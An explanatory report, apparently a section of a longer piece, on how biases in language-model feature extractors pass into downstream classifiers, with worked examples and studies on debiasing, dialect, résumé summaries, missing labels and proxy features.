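The biases in these models were unusually strong because the researchers had planted or exaggerated them. But Salman and colleagues also found that biases transferred from ordinary ImageNet models. Overlaying a chain-link pattern on test images skewed the predictions of classifiers built on those models, but not of classifiers trained from scratch.

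### The linear algebra

Salman and colleagues motivate their experiments with an argument about logistic regression. Suppose the weights *w* start from an earlier task and training adjusts them one example at a time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of example *i*, *yᵢ* is its label, σ turns log-odds into a probability, and η is the step size. Every update is a multiple of some training embedding. So if a direction *v* is at right angles to all the training embeddings, training never changes *w* · *v*, and the classifier keeps whatever sensitivity to *v* its initial weights gave it.

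If the master's programme has 200 past decisions and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, at least 3,896 independent directions are at right angles to every embedding in its training data.

However, this argument depends on weights carried over from an earlier task, so it does not apply directly to most two-stage classifiers. Ridge regression carries over no weights, and its solution puts zero weight on directions that are missing from the training data. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the new last layer also started from random weights, so the bias must have come through the frozen features.

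Write φ(*x*) for the embedding of an input *x*, and *x*′ for the same input with a yellow square added. The square changes the classifier's score by

$$w \cdot \big(\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big)$$

The frozen layers had presumably learned to respond to a square with some of the same features that they used for dogs. Those features also help recognise other things, so the new classifier gives them weight, and a square then changes its score. If no training picture contains a square, nothing in training discourages this. Balanced data do discourage it, but training the classifier can change only *w*. If the square alters different pictures in different ways, or if the features it affects are too useful to give up, no choice of *w* removes the effect completely. Retraining all the layers can also change φ.

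### Why fair labels may not be enough

In the earlier worked example, the extractor underrated everyone in group B by 0.5, but training on fair labels removed the gap completely if the features revealed the group. Embeddings usually reveal it, and Isley and colleagues could predict applicants' gender from embeddings almost perfectly. This suggests that fair labels might also protect a regression on embeddings from the extractor's bias.

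But the worked example had no penalty on large weights. A classifier on embeddings nearly always needs one, since it often has more weights than training examples. Suppose the embedding contains two relevant numbers. One measures quality but is 0.5 too low for group B, and the other is 0 for everyone in group A and 0.2 for everyone in group B. The second number reveals the group exactly, though on a small scale. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

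$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - b_0 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

With λ = 0, the regression gives the group number a weight of 2.5, which adds back exactly the missing 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the weight is only 1.2, and group B's predictions are still 0.24 too low relative to group A's. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.39, which is most of the original error.

The penalty also limits the harm from biased labels. If the extractor is accurate but the labels underrate group B by 0.5, a penalty of 0.01 cuts the resulting gap from 0.50 to 0.25. In general, a stronger penalty reduces how much the labels can change what the extractor has emphasised, whether the change would be good or bad. Small training sets usually need stronger penalties, so classifiers trained on them keep more of the extractor's own tendencies.

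### An experiment with frozen language models

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) reduced a language model's gender bias and measured whether a logistic regression on its embeddings became fairer.

The researchers used three datasets that are common in fairness research. Adult has 48,842 people from a US census, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. ACS Employment has 22,835 people from a 2018 survey in Utah, and the task is to predict who has a job. German Credit has 1,000 borrowers, and the task is to sort them into good and bad risks. The researchers turned each table row into text, such as "hours-per-week is 50. sex is Male. age is 31", and fed it to a frozen language model: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) or Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion).

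Intrinsic bias was measured by asking each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and comparing the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". Before any changes, Llama assigned an average probability of 78% to the stereotyped answers and 22% to the opposite answers, a gap of 56 points.

Their debiasing method, *fairness-aware concept unlearning*, retrains the language model on such questions before anyone uses it as an extractor. It minimises a weighted combination of four quantities:

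$$c_1 A + c_2 G + c_3 N - c_4 S$$

The *c*'s are positive constants. *S* is the model's usual training loss on the stereotyped answer, and it has a minus sign, so training makes this answer less likely. *A* is the same loss on the opposite answer, which becomes more likely. *G*, the gap term, is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it pushes them to be equal. *N* keeps the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to what they were. The gap term was essential because, without it, Gemma went from favouring the stereotype to giving the opposite answer with a probability of almost 100%.

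With all four terms, the gap fell from 56 points to 6 in Llama, from 61 to 9 in Gemma, and from 42 to 3 in Phi. The next table shows the effect on the classifiers. "Parity" is the demographic parity gap between men and women, and "odds" is the equalized odds gap, both in percentage points. Arzaghi and colleagues add the differences in true and false positive rates together instead of taking the larger one, so their odds figures can reach 200.

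| | ACS parity | ACS odds | Adult parity | Adult odds | Credit parity | Credit odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw table, no language model | 21.5 | 61.2 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama, before → after | 8.4 → 7.1 | 26.8 → 25.8 | 30.2 → 29.9 | 31.2 → 29.1 | 7.9 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 15.2 |
| Gemma, before → after | 7.1 → 5.4 | 26.4 → 24.8 | 30.3 → 30.1 | 29.1 → 28.8 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 9.4 → 14.1 |
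| Phi, before → after | 7.5 → 6.3 | 28.7 → 26.1 | 30.3 → 30.2 | 29.2 → 28.7 | 3.8 → 2.4 | 9.7 → 8.2 |

Debiasing narrowed 16 of the 18 gaps, and accuracy hardly changed. Both exceptions were for Gemma on German Credit, where the odds gap grew by half. That dataset has only 1,000 borrowers, so a few different predictions could produce a change that large. The increase may therefore be noise, and so may the improvements on German Credit.

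Most of the gains were small. The method removed 85% to 93% of the intrinsic bias it targeted, but only about 1% of the parity gap on Adult and 15% to 24% of the gap on ACS Employment. The largest gain was in the accuracy gap between men and women, which the table omits. On ACS Employment with Gemma, this gap fell from 19.9 points to 10.4. Arzaghi and colleagues say that their results do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between intrinsic bias and downstream fairness. In the table, for example, Gemma had the largest absolute drop in intrinsic bias but also the only setbacks.

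### How much comes from the data?

In the top row of the table, a logistic regression trained on the raw Adult data has a parity gap of 32.6 points, so large gaps can arise without a language model. Using embeddings instead only lowers the gap to about 30 points, and the gaps for the three extractors are within 0.1 points of each other before debiasing. Nearly all of the disparity on this dataset therefore seems to come from the data.

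The difference between two rows doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from the extractor. In ACS Employment, 51% of the men and 41% of the women have jobs, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 10 points. The regression on the raw table has a gap of 21.5 points. The extra 11.5 points can't come from a language model, since this regression doesn't use one. They probably come from fitting a crude model to a complicated table. The embeddings give the regression more useful features, which raise its accuracy from 70% to about 75% and bring the gap below 10 points. An extractor could therefore add some bias and still produce a smaller gap than the raw table does.

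Debiasing gives a more direct estimate because it changes the extractor but not the data. However, it measures only the effect of the bias it removes. For example, a model can learn to answer "women" and "men" equally often when asked who struggles with loans, and still represent a woman's work history differently from a man's.

Two other features of the experiment probably make the extractor look less important than it would be in, say, admissions. The text stated each person's sex, so the regression could learn from the labels how sex related to the outcome, regardless of any bias about women in the language model. The text was also a list of facts, such as "Hours-per-week is 50", which require much less interpretation than a letter of recommendation.

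Arzaghi and colleagues also added a copy of each training example with the person's sex switched and the label unchanged. On ACS Employment, this lowered Llama's parity gap only from 8.4 points to 8.0, and debiasing alone lowered it to 7.1. Together they lowered it to 1.4, and the results for Gemma and Phi were similar. One possible explanation is that either the labels or the extractor's associations could produce the same gap, so addressing one did little while the other remained. But the combination barely helped on Adult. On German Credit, it widened Gemma's parity gap, and adding the copies lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

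Switching to a different embedding model is unlikely to keep biased labels out of a system like this. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine embedding models on the same synthetic job applications. With unedited biographies, a small neural network could identify the applicant's gender from any of the models' embeddings at least 96.9% of the time.

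### Reward models keep some of their base model's values

Although labels strongly influence a classifier's behaviour, a 2026 study of *reward models* found that two classifiers trained on the same labels can behave differently when their extractors differ. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its scores then help to train chatbots. "Bias" here means a leaning towards certain values, not a difference between groups of people.

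Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

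The ten models differed in other ways too, so the researchers trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model themselves, using the same method and the same 77,000 preference pairs for both. The difference between the two shrank during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. It was already present before any reward training, in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to the same words.

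With more training data, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank, and it mostly disappeared at about 100,000 pairs or more. But a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another research group's reward models, also built on Llama and Gemma, still differed considerably from each other after more than 630,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues trained these reward models by adding a small number of trainable weights throughout the language model, so training could adjust the internal representations as well as the final score. In a typical two-stage classifier, the extractor is frozen and there are only hundreds or thousands of labels, rather than 77,000. Both facts suggest that such a classifier would keep at least as much of its extractor's biases. The other research group's models also support this, because their training method was designed to preserve the language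 model's original abilities, which may be why the difference lasted so long.

The comparison applies less well to a classifier that predicts employment after training on thousands of examples much like the ones it will face later. Such a classifier depends less on its extractor's biases. Preference data, by contrast, probably contain very few questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels gave the reward models little guidance on how to rank "Love" and "Freedom". Similarly, the yellow squares were missing from the new training pictures. For the master's programme, the risk would be greatest with applicants unlike any it has assessed before, perhaps because they come from a country with no previous applicants.

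### Fair answers from biased internal states

An embedding can also contain a bias that never appears in the language model's own answers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to approve or deny invented mortgage applications. The applications came in 1,500 pairs, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Its answers differed in only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

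The researchers then examined the model's internal vectors just before it answered. For each layer, they subtracted the vector for the white name from the vector for the Black name and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The difference was much smaller when both names in a pair came from the same racial group, so changing the name alone doesn't explain the effect.

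Even at its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the vectors. To test whether it could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it back while the model processed applications. When they pushed the vectors of 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average in certain middle layers, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing the vectors of rejected Black applicants towards the white average changed far fewer decisions. These results show that the difference lies along a direction that can affect mortgage decisions, and that the model's later layers normally stop it from doing so. They don't show that the model was close to discriminating, because names alone never produce such a large shift.

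A two-stage classifier trained on the internal vectors would not have those later layers. Tripathy and Buckmann did not train one, but the effect of a name on a linear classifier can be calculated. If μ is the average change in the vector when a white name is replaced with a Black one, and *w* holds the classifier's weights, the replacement changes the log-odds by *w* · μ on average. The classifier learns its weights from the lender's past decisions. If those decisions were biased against Black applicants, the classifier can use μ to reproduce the bias, even though the language model's own decisions did not favor either group. If the lender's decisions were fair, *w* · μ could be close to zero, but it need not be, because μ may overlap with directions that predict repayment for other reasons.

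Which layer the vectors come from might matter. The last layer may be less safe than the drop from 1,200 to 8 between the last two layers suggests. The paired vectors were also slightly less similar in direction in the last layer, so at least some of the drop could be a change of scale, which a regression that standardises its inputs would undo. A lender who had checked the model's verdicts by swapping names would therefore need to repeat the test on the regression.

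## Do readable features scored by a language model carry its biases?

Readable features scored by a language model often carry its biases, and the risk seems greater when the extractor has to judge something than when it can look the answer up. The downstream classifier receives only the scores, but the extractor reads the whole application before scoring it, including the applicant's name, dialect and hobbies, and any of these can change the scores. Except in the credit example at the end, "bias" in this section means that a feature's recorded value differs between groups of people for reasons outside the feature's stated meaning.

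### From a text to a recorded value

To score clarity of writing, the extractor receives one long sequence: the rubric, any role or background ("you are an admissions officer"), the question, the applicant's text and the permitted answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* calls this sequence *s* and writes the probability that the model answers with a particular word or digit *t* as

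$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

Here *z*ₜ is the model's raw score for *t*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The recorded value is either the most probable answer or a random draw from these probabilities. Everything in *s* can affect the raw scores for "3" and "4", not only the evidence about clarity, so a name can shift them just as a badly built sentence can.

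How much of this shift reaches the classifier depends on what the programme records. Suppose an essay gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45 under a man's name, and the probabilities are reversed under a woman's name. If the programme records the most probable score, the woman loses a full point. If it records the average weighted by probability, she loses a tenth of a point (3.45 instead of 3.55). For a better essay, the probability of a 4 might be 0.90 under his name and 0.80 under hers. The most probable score is then 4 under either name, but the weighted averages still differ by a tenth of a point. Recording whole points therefore hides the bias for most applicants and concentrates it on those near a boundary between scores.

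Some variation in a language model's scores has nothing to do with the applicant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times in identical words, and the probability of a given answer ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Scoring one essay under two names therefore proves very little about bias, and a tester needs many essays or many repetitions.

### Looked-up and judged features

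A looked-up feature, such as the applicant's degree or the number of years worked, has an answer that a careful reader could point to in the text. A judged feature, such as leadership or professionalism, requires the extractor to decide what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. Many features fall in between. For "years of relevant experience", the extractor can look up the years but has to judge whether a job such as running a family shop is relevant.

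One reason to expect more bias in judged features is that a model given a vague criterion falls back on surface qualities such as fluency or promotional language, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation*. In the paper, a model compared the same two business plans on three criteria. Its answers for "more likely to succeed" and "better idea" were statistically indistinguishable, while those for "better written" differed from both by 12 to 13 percentage points. That difference is reasonable, since a well-written plan can describe a bad idea. The similarity between the first two is more worrying, because a rubric with both features might record one general impression twice.

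The closest thing to a direct test is a medical study, *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models label sentences from clinical notes for six circumstances that affect patients' health: employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. They then inserted words for race, ethnicity or gender into artificial sentences and checked whether the labels changed. ChatGPT's label changed in 21.5% of the pairs of original and altered sentences, and in 27 of the 48 pairs (56%) about social support. It also changed more often when they inserted a female descriptor than a male one.

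Social support requires the most judgment of the six, because people describe help from family and friends in many ways. It was also the hardest to label accurately. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had an F1 score of 0.94 for employment but 0.49 for support. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) When the answer is uncertain, a model's probabilities are close to the boundary between labels, so a small shift can change the label.

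The pattern didn't hold for smaller models that the researchers had trained on labelled notes. These changed 14.3% of their labels, and employment labels changed most often, at 14.4%. Training may have taught them what the hospital's annotators meant by "support", leaving less open to interpretation. So a judged feature may be less exposed to bias if the extractor has been given many examples of how people score it. All of these models are now old, though, and inserting a neutral word might also have changed some labels.

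Such insertions still affect newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and tested six models, including some from 2025 and 2026. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, and even the most stable model, MedGemma 27B, changed 16.0% of its answers. These figures probably overstate the bias, because sex can matter to a diagnosis and the added sentence often made the patient 45 years old, even in a case about a newborn. Choosing a diagnosis also takes far more judgement than extracting a feature such as whether a patient has a job.

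### Prestige, roles and wording

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* also tested whether a famous name changes a judgement. It kept the two business plans fixed and added one sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed one of them. Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, served as the unknown name. Thiel's and Musk's names each shifted the answers by 12 to 13 points compared with Kazemi's.

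The paper treats this as a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises the score for another. But the question was which business was more likely to succeed, and a billionaire's backing may really improve its chances. The name Saeid Kazemi is also recognisably Iranian, so fame may not explain the whole gap, and the result comes from a single pair of plans. Still, the same thing could happen in admissions. A letter from a famous professor might raise the score for clarity of writing as well as the score for letters, where it arguably should count. Applicants from groups with less access to famous professors would then get lower clarity scores for equally clear essays.

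Changes to the prompt had even larger effects. When the model answered as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder, its answers shifted by 85 points, and merely rearranging the clauses of the question shifted them by 8 to 28 points. These effects are less of a problem for fairness than they look, because a programme uses the same prompt for everyone, and the classifier's intercept absorbs a change that is equal for all. It can't absorb a cue that appears in only some applicants' texts. (A role can do harm too, if it makes the extractor value things that one group mentions more often.)

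### Summaries of résumés

Some systems have a language model summarise a text before another step scores it. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues tested the summarising step in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), using 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 from a public collection. They gave each résumé first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, always with the surname Williams, and sometimes added matching clubs, awards and volunteer work. Six models then summarised the résumés. The researchers measured each summary's reading ease, reading time, positivity and subjectivity, and how favourably it portrayed the person. They checked with human resources staff that these measures tracked which summaries people preferred.

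Almost none of the statistical tests found a difference by gender. Five of the six models produced differences by race, and the worst, Mixtral 8x7B, did so in 16.8% of tests on average. Each test covered many résumés, so this figure is not the share of applicants who got a worse summary. A downstream classifier that used a summary's tone as a feature would inherit these differences, but one that used only the dates and degrees might not, since the study measured how the summaries were written rather than whether their facts were correct.

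In a separate experiment, Seshadri and colleagues used embedding models to rank the résumés against job adverts. As a control, they swapped names within the same group, which pushed résumés out of the top places about as often as swapping in a name from a different group. For one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the résumés in its top five. So part of what looks like prejudice after a name swap may be a general oversensitivity to small changes. Applicants can still lose places because of this oversensitivity, but if it raises scores as often as it lowers them, it acts like random noise, whereas a shift against one group lowers that group's average.

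### Social signals in clinic visits

Features such as warmth, dominance and irritation depend heavily on judgment, unlike features that can be looked up. In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to detect 20 such signals in three-minute pieces of transcripts from 91 real visits to primary care doctors. They compared how often each model reported a signal for white and non-white patients, using the four-fifths rule, which flags a disparity if one group's rate is less than 80% of the other's.

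Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, failed on six signals: dominance and irritation in both doctor and patient, the patient's interactivity, and how hurried the doctor was. Two much smaller models, Flan-T5 and Gemma 2, failed on none.

This doesn't make the small models meaningfully fairer. Flan-T5 averaged a balanced accuracy of about 0.51 and Gemma between 0.47 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that guesses treats patients alike only because it can't tell a warm doctor from a cold one. Llama scored between 0.56 and 0.59, which is not much better but high enough that some real differences could show up.

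Doctors may behave differently towards patients of different races, and the study compared actual visits instead of changing the race in one transcript. Llama's six disparities could therefore be bias, accurate measurement of real differences, or some of each. Only 17 of the visits involved non-white patients, and a few signals never occurred in them. A difference in accuracy between the groups would be better evidence of bias. The study found one for patients' empathy, which the models detected better in non-white patients by about 11 points, although the signal was about equally common in both groups.

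### Dialect

The best evidence about a specific cue concerns dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. They inserted tweets in African American English, and tweets with the same meaning in Standard American English, into sentences like "A person who says [tweet] is ..." and recorded the probabilities that language models gave to different adjectives. Words such as "lazy" and "dirty" were more likely after the African American English tweets.

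*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the same models produced mostly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt named the group. The gap between these two results was especially wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. So training had changed the models' output about a named group without removing their associations with the group's way of speaking. Larger models also had this problem.

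In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used a method much more like a rubric. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness, articulation and laziness. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs, each made up of a tweet in African American English and a crowd worker's translation into Standard American English. The models rated the African American English versions lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher on aggression.

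The bias grew when a model saw both versions side by side, though less consistently in other versions of Llama. This is slightly reassuring for two-stage classifiers, whose extractors usually score one text at a time, but features built by having a model compare applicants in pairs are likely to be more biased. The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialect. That seems to contradict the earlier finding about named groups, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, while Kondapally and colleagues named only a way of writing. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

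Whether a lower score is an error depends on the feature. If a programme defines "clarity" as conformity to formal written English, a lower score for dialect follows the rubric correctly, and the problem is the rubric itself. A lower score for intelligence or determination is an error, since both versions of a tweet express the same thing.

All three models date from 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave, but the likely causes of the bias may remain. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models tend to score other varieties of English higher.

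Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training the models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard version had received. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the differences in scores for intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation when the model rated tweets separately, but it helped less consistently when the model compared them side by side. Telling a model in the prompt to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

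### When the extractor gives no answer

An extractor can also leave a feature blank. If it does so more often for one group, the blanks are a form of bias, even if every value it provides is correct.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this for race guessed from a person's name, a feature that social scientists often extract. They drew 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each voter's full name and the country code "US", and required it to answer with a racial category or "Unknown".

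Among the 17,998 voters who reported one of the four main categories, Haiku labelled only 50.5%. It was right about 89.3% of those, the highest figure of any tool in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of the voters and was right about 78.6% of those, and Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 95.6% and was right about 73.5%. Haiku's coverage was very uneven:

| Self-reported race | Labelled by Haiku | Correct, among those labelled | Correct, among all |
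|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% |

Haiku's high accuracy came partly from skipping the hard names. Pyethnicity, an older tool trained on voter files, gives every name a label. It correctly labelled 90.0% of the voters Haiku had labelled, but only 66.6% of those Haiku had skipped. When the researchers let pyethnicity skip half the voters too, keeping only its most confident labels, 94.1% of those labels were correct.

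Most of the blanks came from Haiku refusing to classify voters (about 21% of them) or answering "Unknown" (another 29%). Black voters labeled "Unknown" were older on average (55.0) than those Haiku refused to classify (47.5), while the average for all Black voters in the sample was 50.1. This may be because distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people, which would give the model fewer clues from older people's names. The study couldn't establish this, or determine whether an "Unknown" reflected real uncertainty or safety training.

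These blanks distorted what a researcher would conclude from the labels. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the difference was about 10.3 years according to Haiku's labels. Of the 6.0 extra years, 4.4 came from Haiku leaving some voters unlabelled, and the rest came from wrong labels. Reweighting by race could not correct this, because the voters Haiku labelled were not typical of their race.

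Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's guesses brought the age gap almost exactly back to the truth. But it made another estimate worse. Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Haiku's labels alone gave 34 points, and the combination gave 27, because pyethnicity's wrong labels mixed the groups together. (BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and party jointly from surnames and counties, came within about one point.)

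Race is an unusual feature because safety training can make models refuse to infer it, but Pipal and colleagues found a similar pattern with gender, where refusals were very rare. Given 10,000 Chinese first names in Latin letters, Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of them. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, but Haiku also gave no gender for most of the names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time. It gave a gender for nearly all of 300 political scientists, most of whom had Western names. An extractor might similarly leave "quantitative preparation" blank more often for applicants whose transcripts come from a country poorly covered in its training data.

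### What a classifier does with "unknown"

A researcher can drop people with missing values, but an admissions programme has to decide about everyone. The earlier applicant, with scores of 4 for clarity, 3 for preparation and 4 for letters, had a predicted probability of 0.65. If the extractor returns "unknown" for preparation and the software stores it as 0, the log-odds fall by 3 and the probability drops to 0.08. If the software fills in a typical score of 3 instead, this applicant is unaffected. But for an applicant with the same other scores who deserved a 5 for preparation, the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.65. Among people with unreadable transcripts, filling in a typical score therefore hurts the strongest most.

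A more careful programme would treat "unknown" as an input of its own. It adds a feature *u*, which is 1 if the score is missing and 0 otherwise, and lets the regression learn a weight for it. Logistic regression without a penalty then chooses the weights so that

$$\sum_{i:\,u_i=1} \hat{p}_i = \sum_{i:\,u_i=1} y_i$$

where *p̂*ᵢ is the predicted probability for past applicant *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the reviewers favoured that applicant and 0 if not. In words, the average prediction for applicants with a missing score equals the share of them that the reviewers favoured. If the reviewers favoured 10 out of 100, perhaps because they couldn't read the transcripts either, new applicants with the same blank will start from that 10%. If the reviewers took the trouble to interpret the transcripts and judged them fairly, the average will be fair too, but the classifier still can't tell a strong transcript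 from a weak one.

A blank can also indicate a person's race. Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the probability that a person with a blank is Black would be 0.750 / (0.750 + 0.182), or about 80%. In a similar pool of Black and white voters, it would be 53%, barely above chance, because Haiku also gave no usable label for most white voters.

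Pipal and colleagues showed that this information can improve estimates of race. A standard method that estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods is right 74.1% of the time. When they added a language model's answers, counting a refusal and an "Unknown" as different answers, accuracy rose to 77.9–79.4%, depending on the model. Haiku's answers helped even though half of them were blank, because whether and how it declined was related to race. A downstream classifier could learn the same relationship from past decisions without anyone intending it to.

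The weight on "unknown" is also sensitive to the prompt, because small changes can alter which voters the model labels "unknown". In a trial with 200 voters, describing the task as academic research raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82% and lowered its accuracy from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead lowered its coverage to 1%. In a separate test, adding the voter's county to the name cut coverage from 54% to 31%, even though the county makes the guess easier. A programme that changes its prompt or extractor would therefore need to refit the classifier.

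Leaving out the "unknown" option doesn't solve the problem. Butler and colleagues required a 0 or a 1 for every feature. With such a format, an essay that never mentions teamwork gets the same 0 as one that describes the applicant refusing to work with others.

### A biased verdict and a balanced classifier

Butler and colleagues' credit task also provides the best evidence for the opposite conclusion, that a two-stage classifier can avoid a bias of the model that extracts its features. When asked to judge credit reports written out as text, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 81% of a balanced test set "at risk" and averaged 50.7% accuracy. Logistic regression on ten yes-or-no features from the same model reached 69.0% accuracy with balanced predictions.

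A regression removes this bias almost automatically because the bias was towards one answer, not against a group of people. An ordinary intercept makes the average predicted probability match the share of risky borrowers in the training data, even if the features are poor. It does not correct scores that are too low for only one group.

The balance is therefore weak evidence about isolation, but the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence. Haiku's verdict caught 80% to 84% of the risky borrowers and wrongly flagged 74% to 86% of the others, so it contained almost no information about who was risky, and a stricter cutoff could not have fixed that. The features from the same model were still informative, so a model can judge the outcome badly and still produce useful features.

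Haiku's bias didn't distort the features here because extracting them took little judgement. A short script could have computed all ten features, such as whether the borrower had fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts, from the original table. The regression, not Haiku, set the weight of each feature, and it was fitted to real outcomes.

The experiment did not compare groups of borrowers, and Butler and colleagues say checks for fairness and proxy discrimination were beyond its scope. They also warn that a badly calibrated extractor can corrupt a transparent classifier, and recommend testing the accuracy of the features separately from that of the predictions.

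They instructed the model to propose only concrete features and to avoid any that required subjective judgement. This worked for credit reports, but for a task about emotions in online comments, the model still proposed subjective features such as rhetorical questions and "eye-roll language". The regression on those features was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the direct verdict, a much smaller gain than on credit risk.

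## How do features reveal group membership that nobody recorded?

Features can reveal group membership when they predict it, alone or in combination. Such features are called *proxies*. A programme that deletes gender from its files may still record that an applicant studied nursing or captained a rugby team. Isley and colleagues describe a hiring algorithm at Amazon that penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the algorithm copied past bias against women. The word could also have stood in for a job-relevant quality that differs between men and women but was missing from the features. In that case, the algorithm would have learned the penalty even from fair labels.

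A proxy can help the classifier correct the extractor's errors or copy biased labels, as in the earlier worked example, so a proxy isn't a bias in itself.

### Many weak clues

Suppose half the applicants to the master's programme are women, and the extractor answers one yes-or-no question about each applicant, such as whether the essay mentions volunteering. The answer is "yes" for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Someone who guesses "woman" for every yes and "man" for every no will be right 60% of the time.

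Now suppose there are 25 questions. Each has one answer that 60% of women and 40% of men get, and within each group the answers are independent of one another. Each answer then raises or lowers the log-odds that the applicant is a woman by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid x)}{P(\text{man}\mid x)} = 0.41 \times (\text{answers typical of women} - \text{answers typical of men})$$

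An applicant with 15 answers typical of women and 10 typical of men has log-odds of about 2 of being a woman, or an 88% probability. Guessing this way is right 73% of the time with 9 questions, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. Accuracy rises more slowly with real features because they overlap. For example, a question about charity work adds little to one about volunteering.

Logistic regression also adds up its weighted features, so it can use these clues without calculating anyone's gender. If past reviewers favoured men, it might learn a weight of −0.1 for each answer typical of women. If the average woman has 15 such answers and the average man has 10, women's log-odds will be 0.5 lower on average, although each answer lowers them by only 0.1.

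### Measuring what the features reveal

To measure this, an auditor needs some applicants whose group is known, perhaps from a voluntary survey. The auditor trains a second classifier, called a *probe*, to predict each applicant's group from the features, and tests it on applicants left out of the training data. The programme never uses the probe to make decisions.

The score has to be compared with chance. If 80% of applicants are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem, and so does balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage correct in each group.

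Balanced accuracy also limits how unequal decisions can be. If *a* is the highest balanced accuracy that any probe could reach, then for any yes-or-no decision based on the same features,

$$\text{demographic parity gap} \le 2a - 1$$

This holds because the decision can itself be used to guess the group. With *a* = 0.60, the gap can reach 20 percentage points. For example, a programme that shortlists everyone who answered "no" to the volunteering question would shortlist 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The 10-point gap in the programme's first year would require an accuracy of only 55%. A probe accuracy barely above chance is therefore not very reassuring, and a better probe might find more information about the group.

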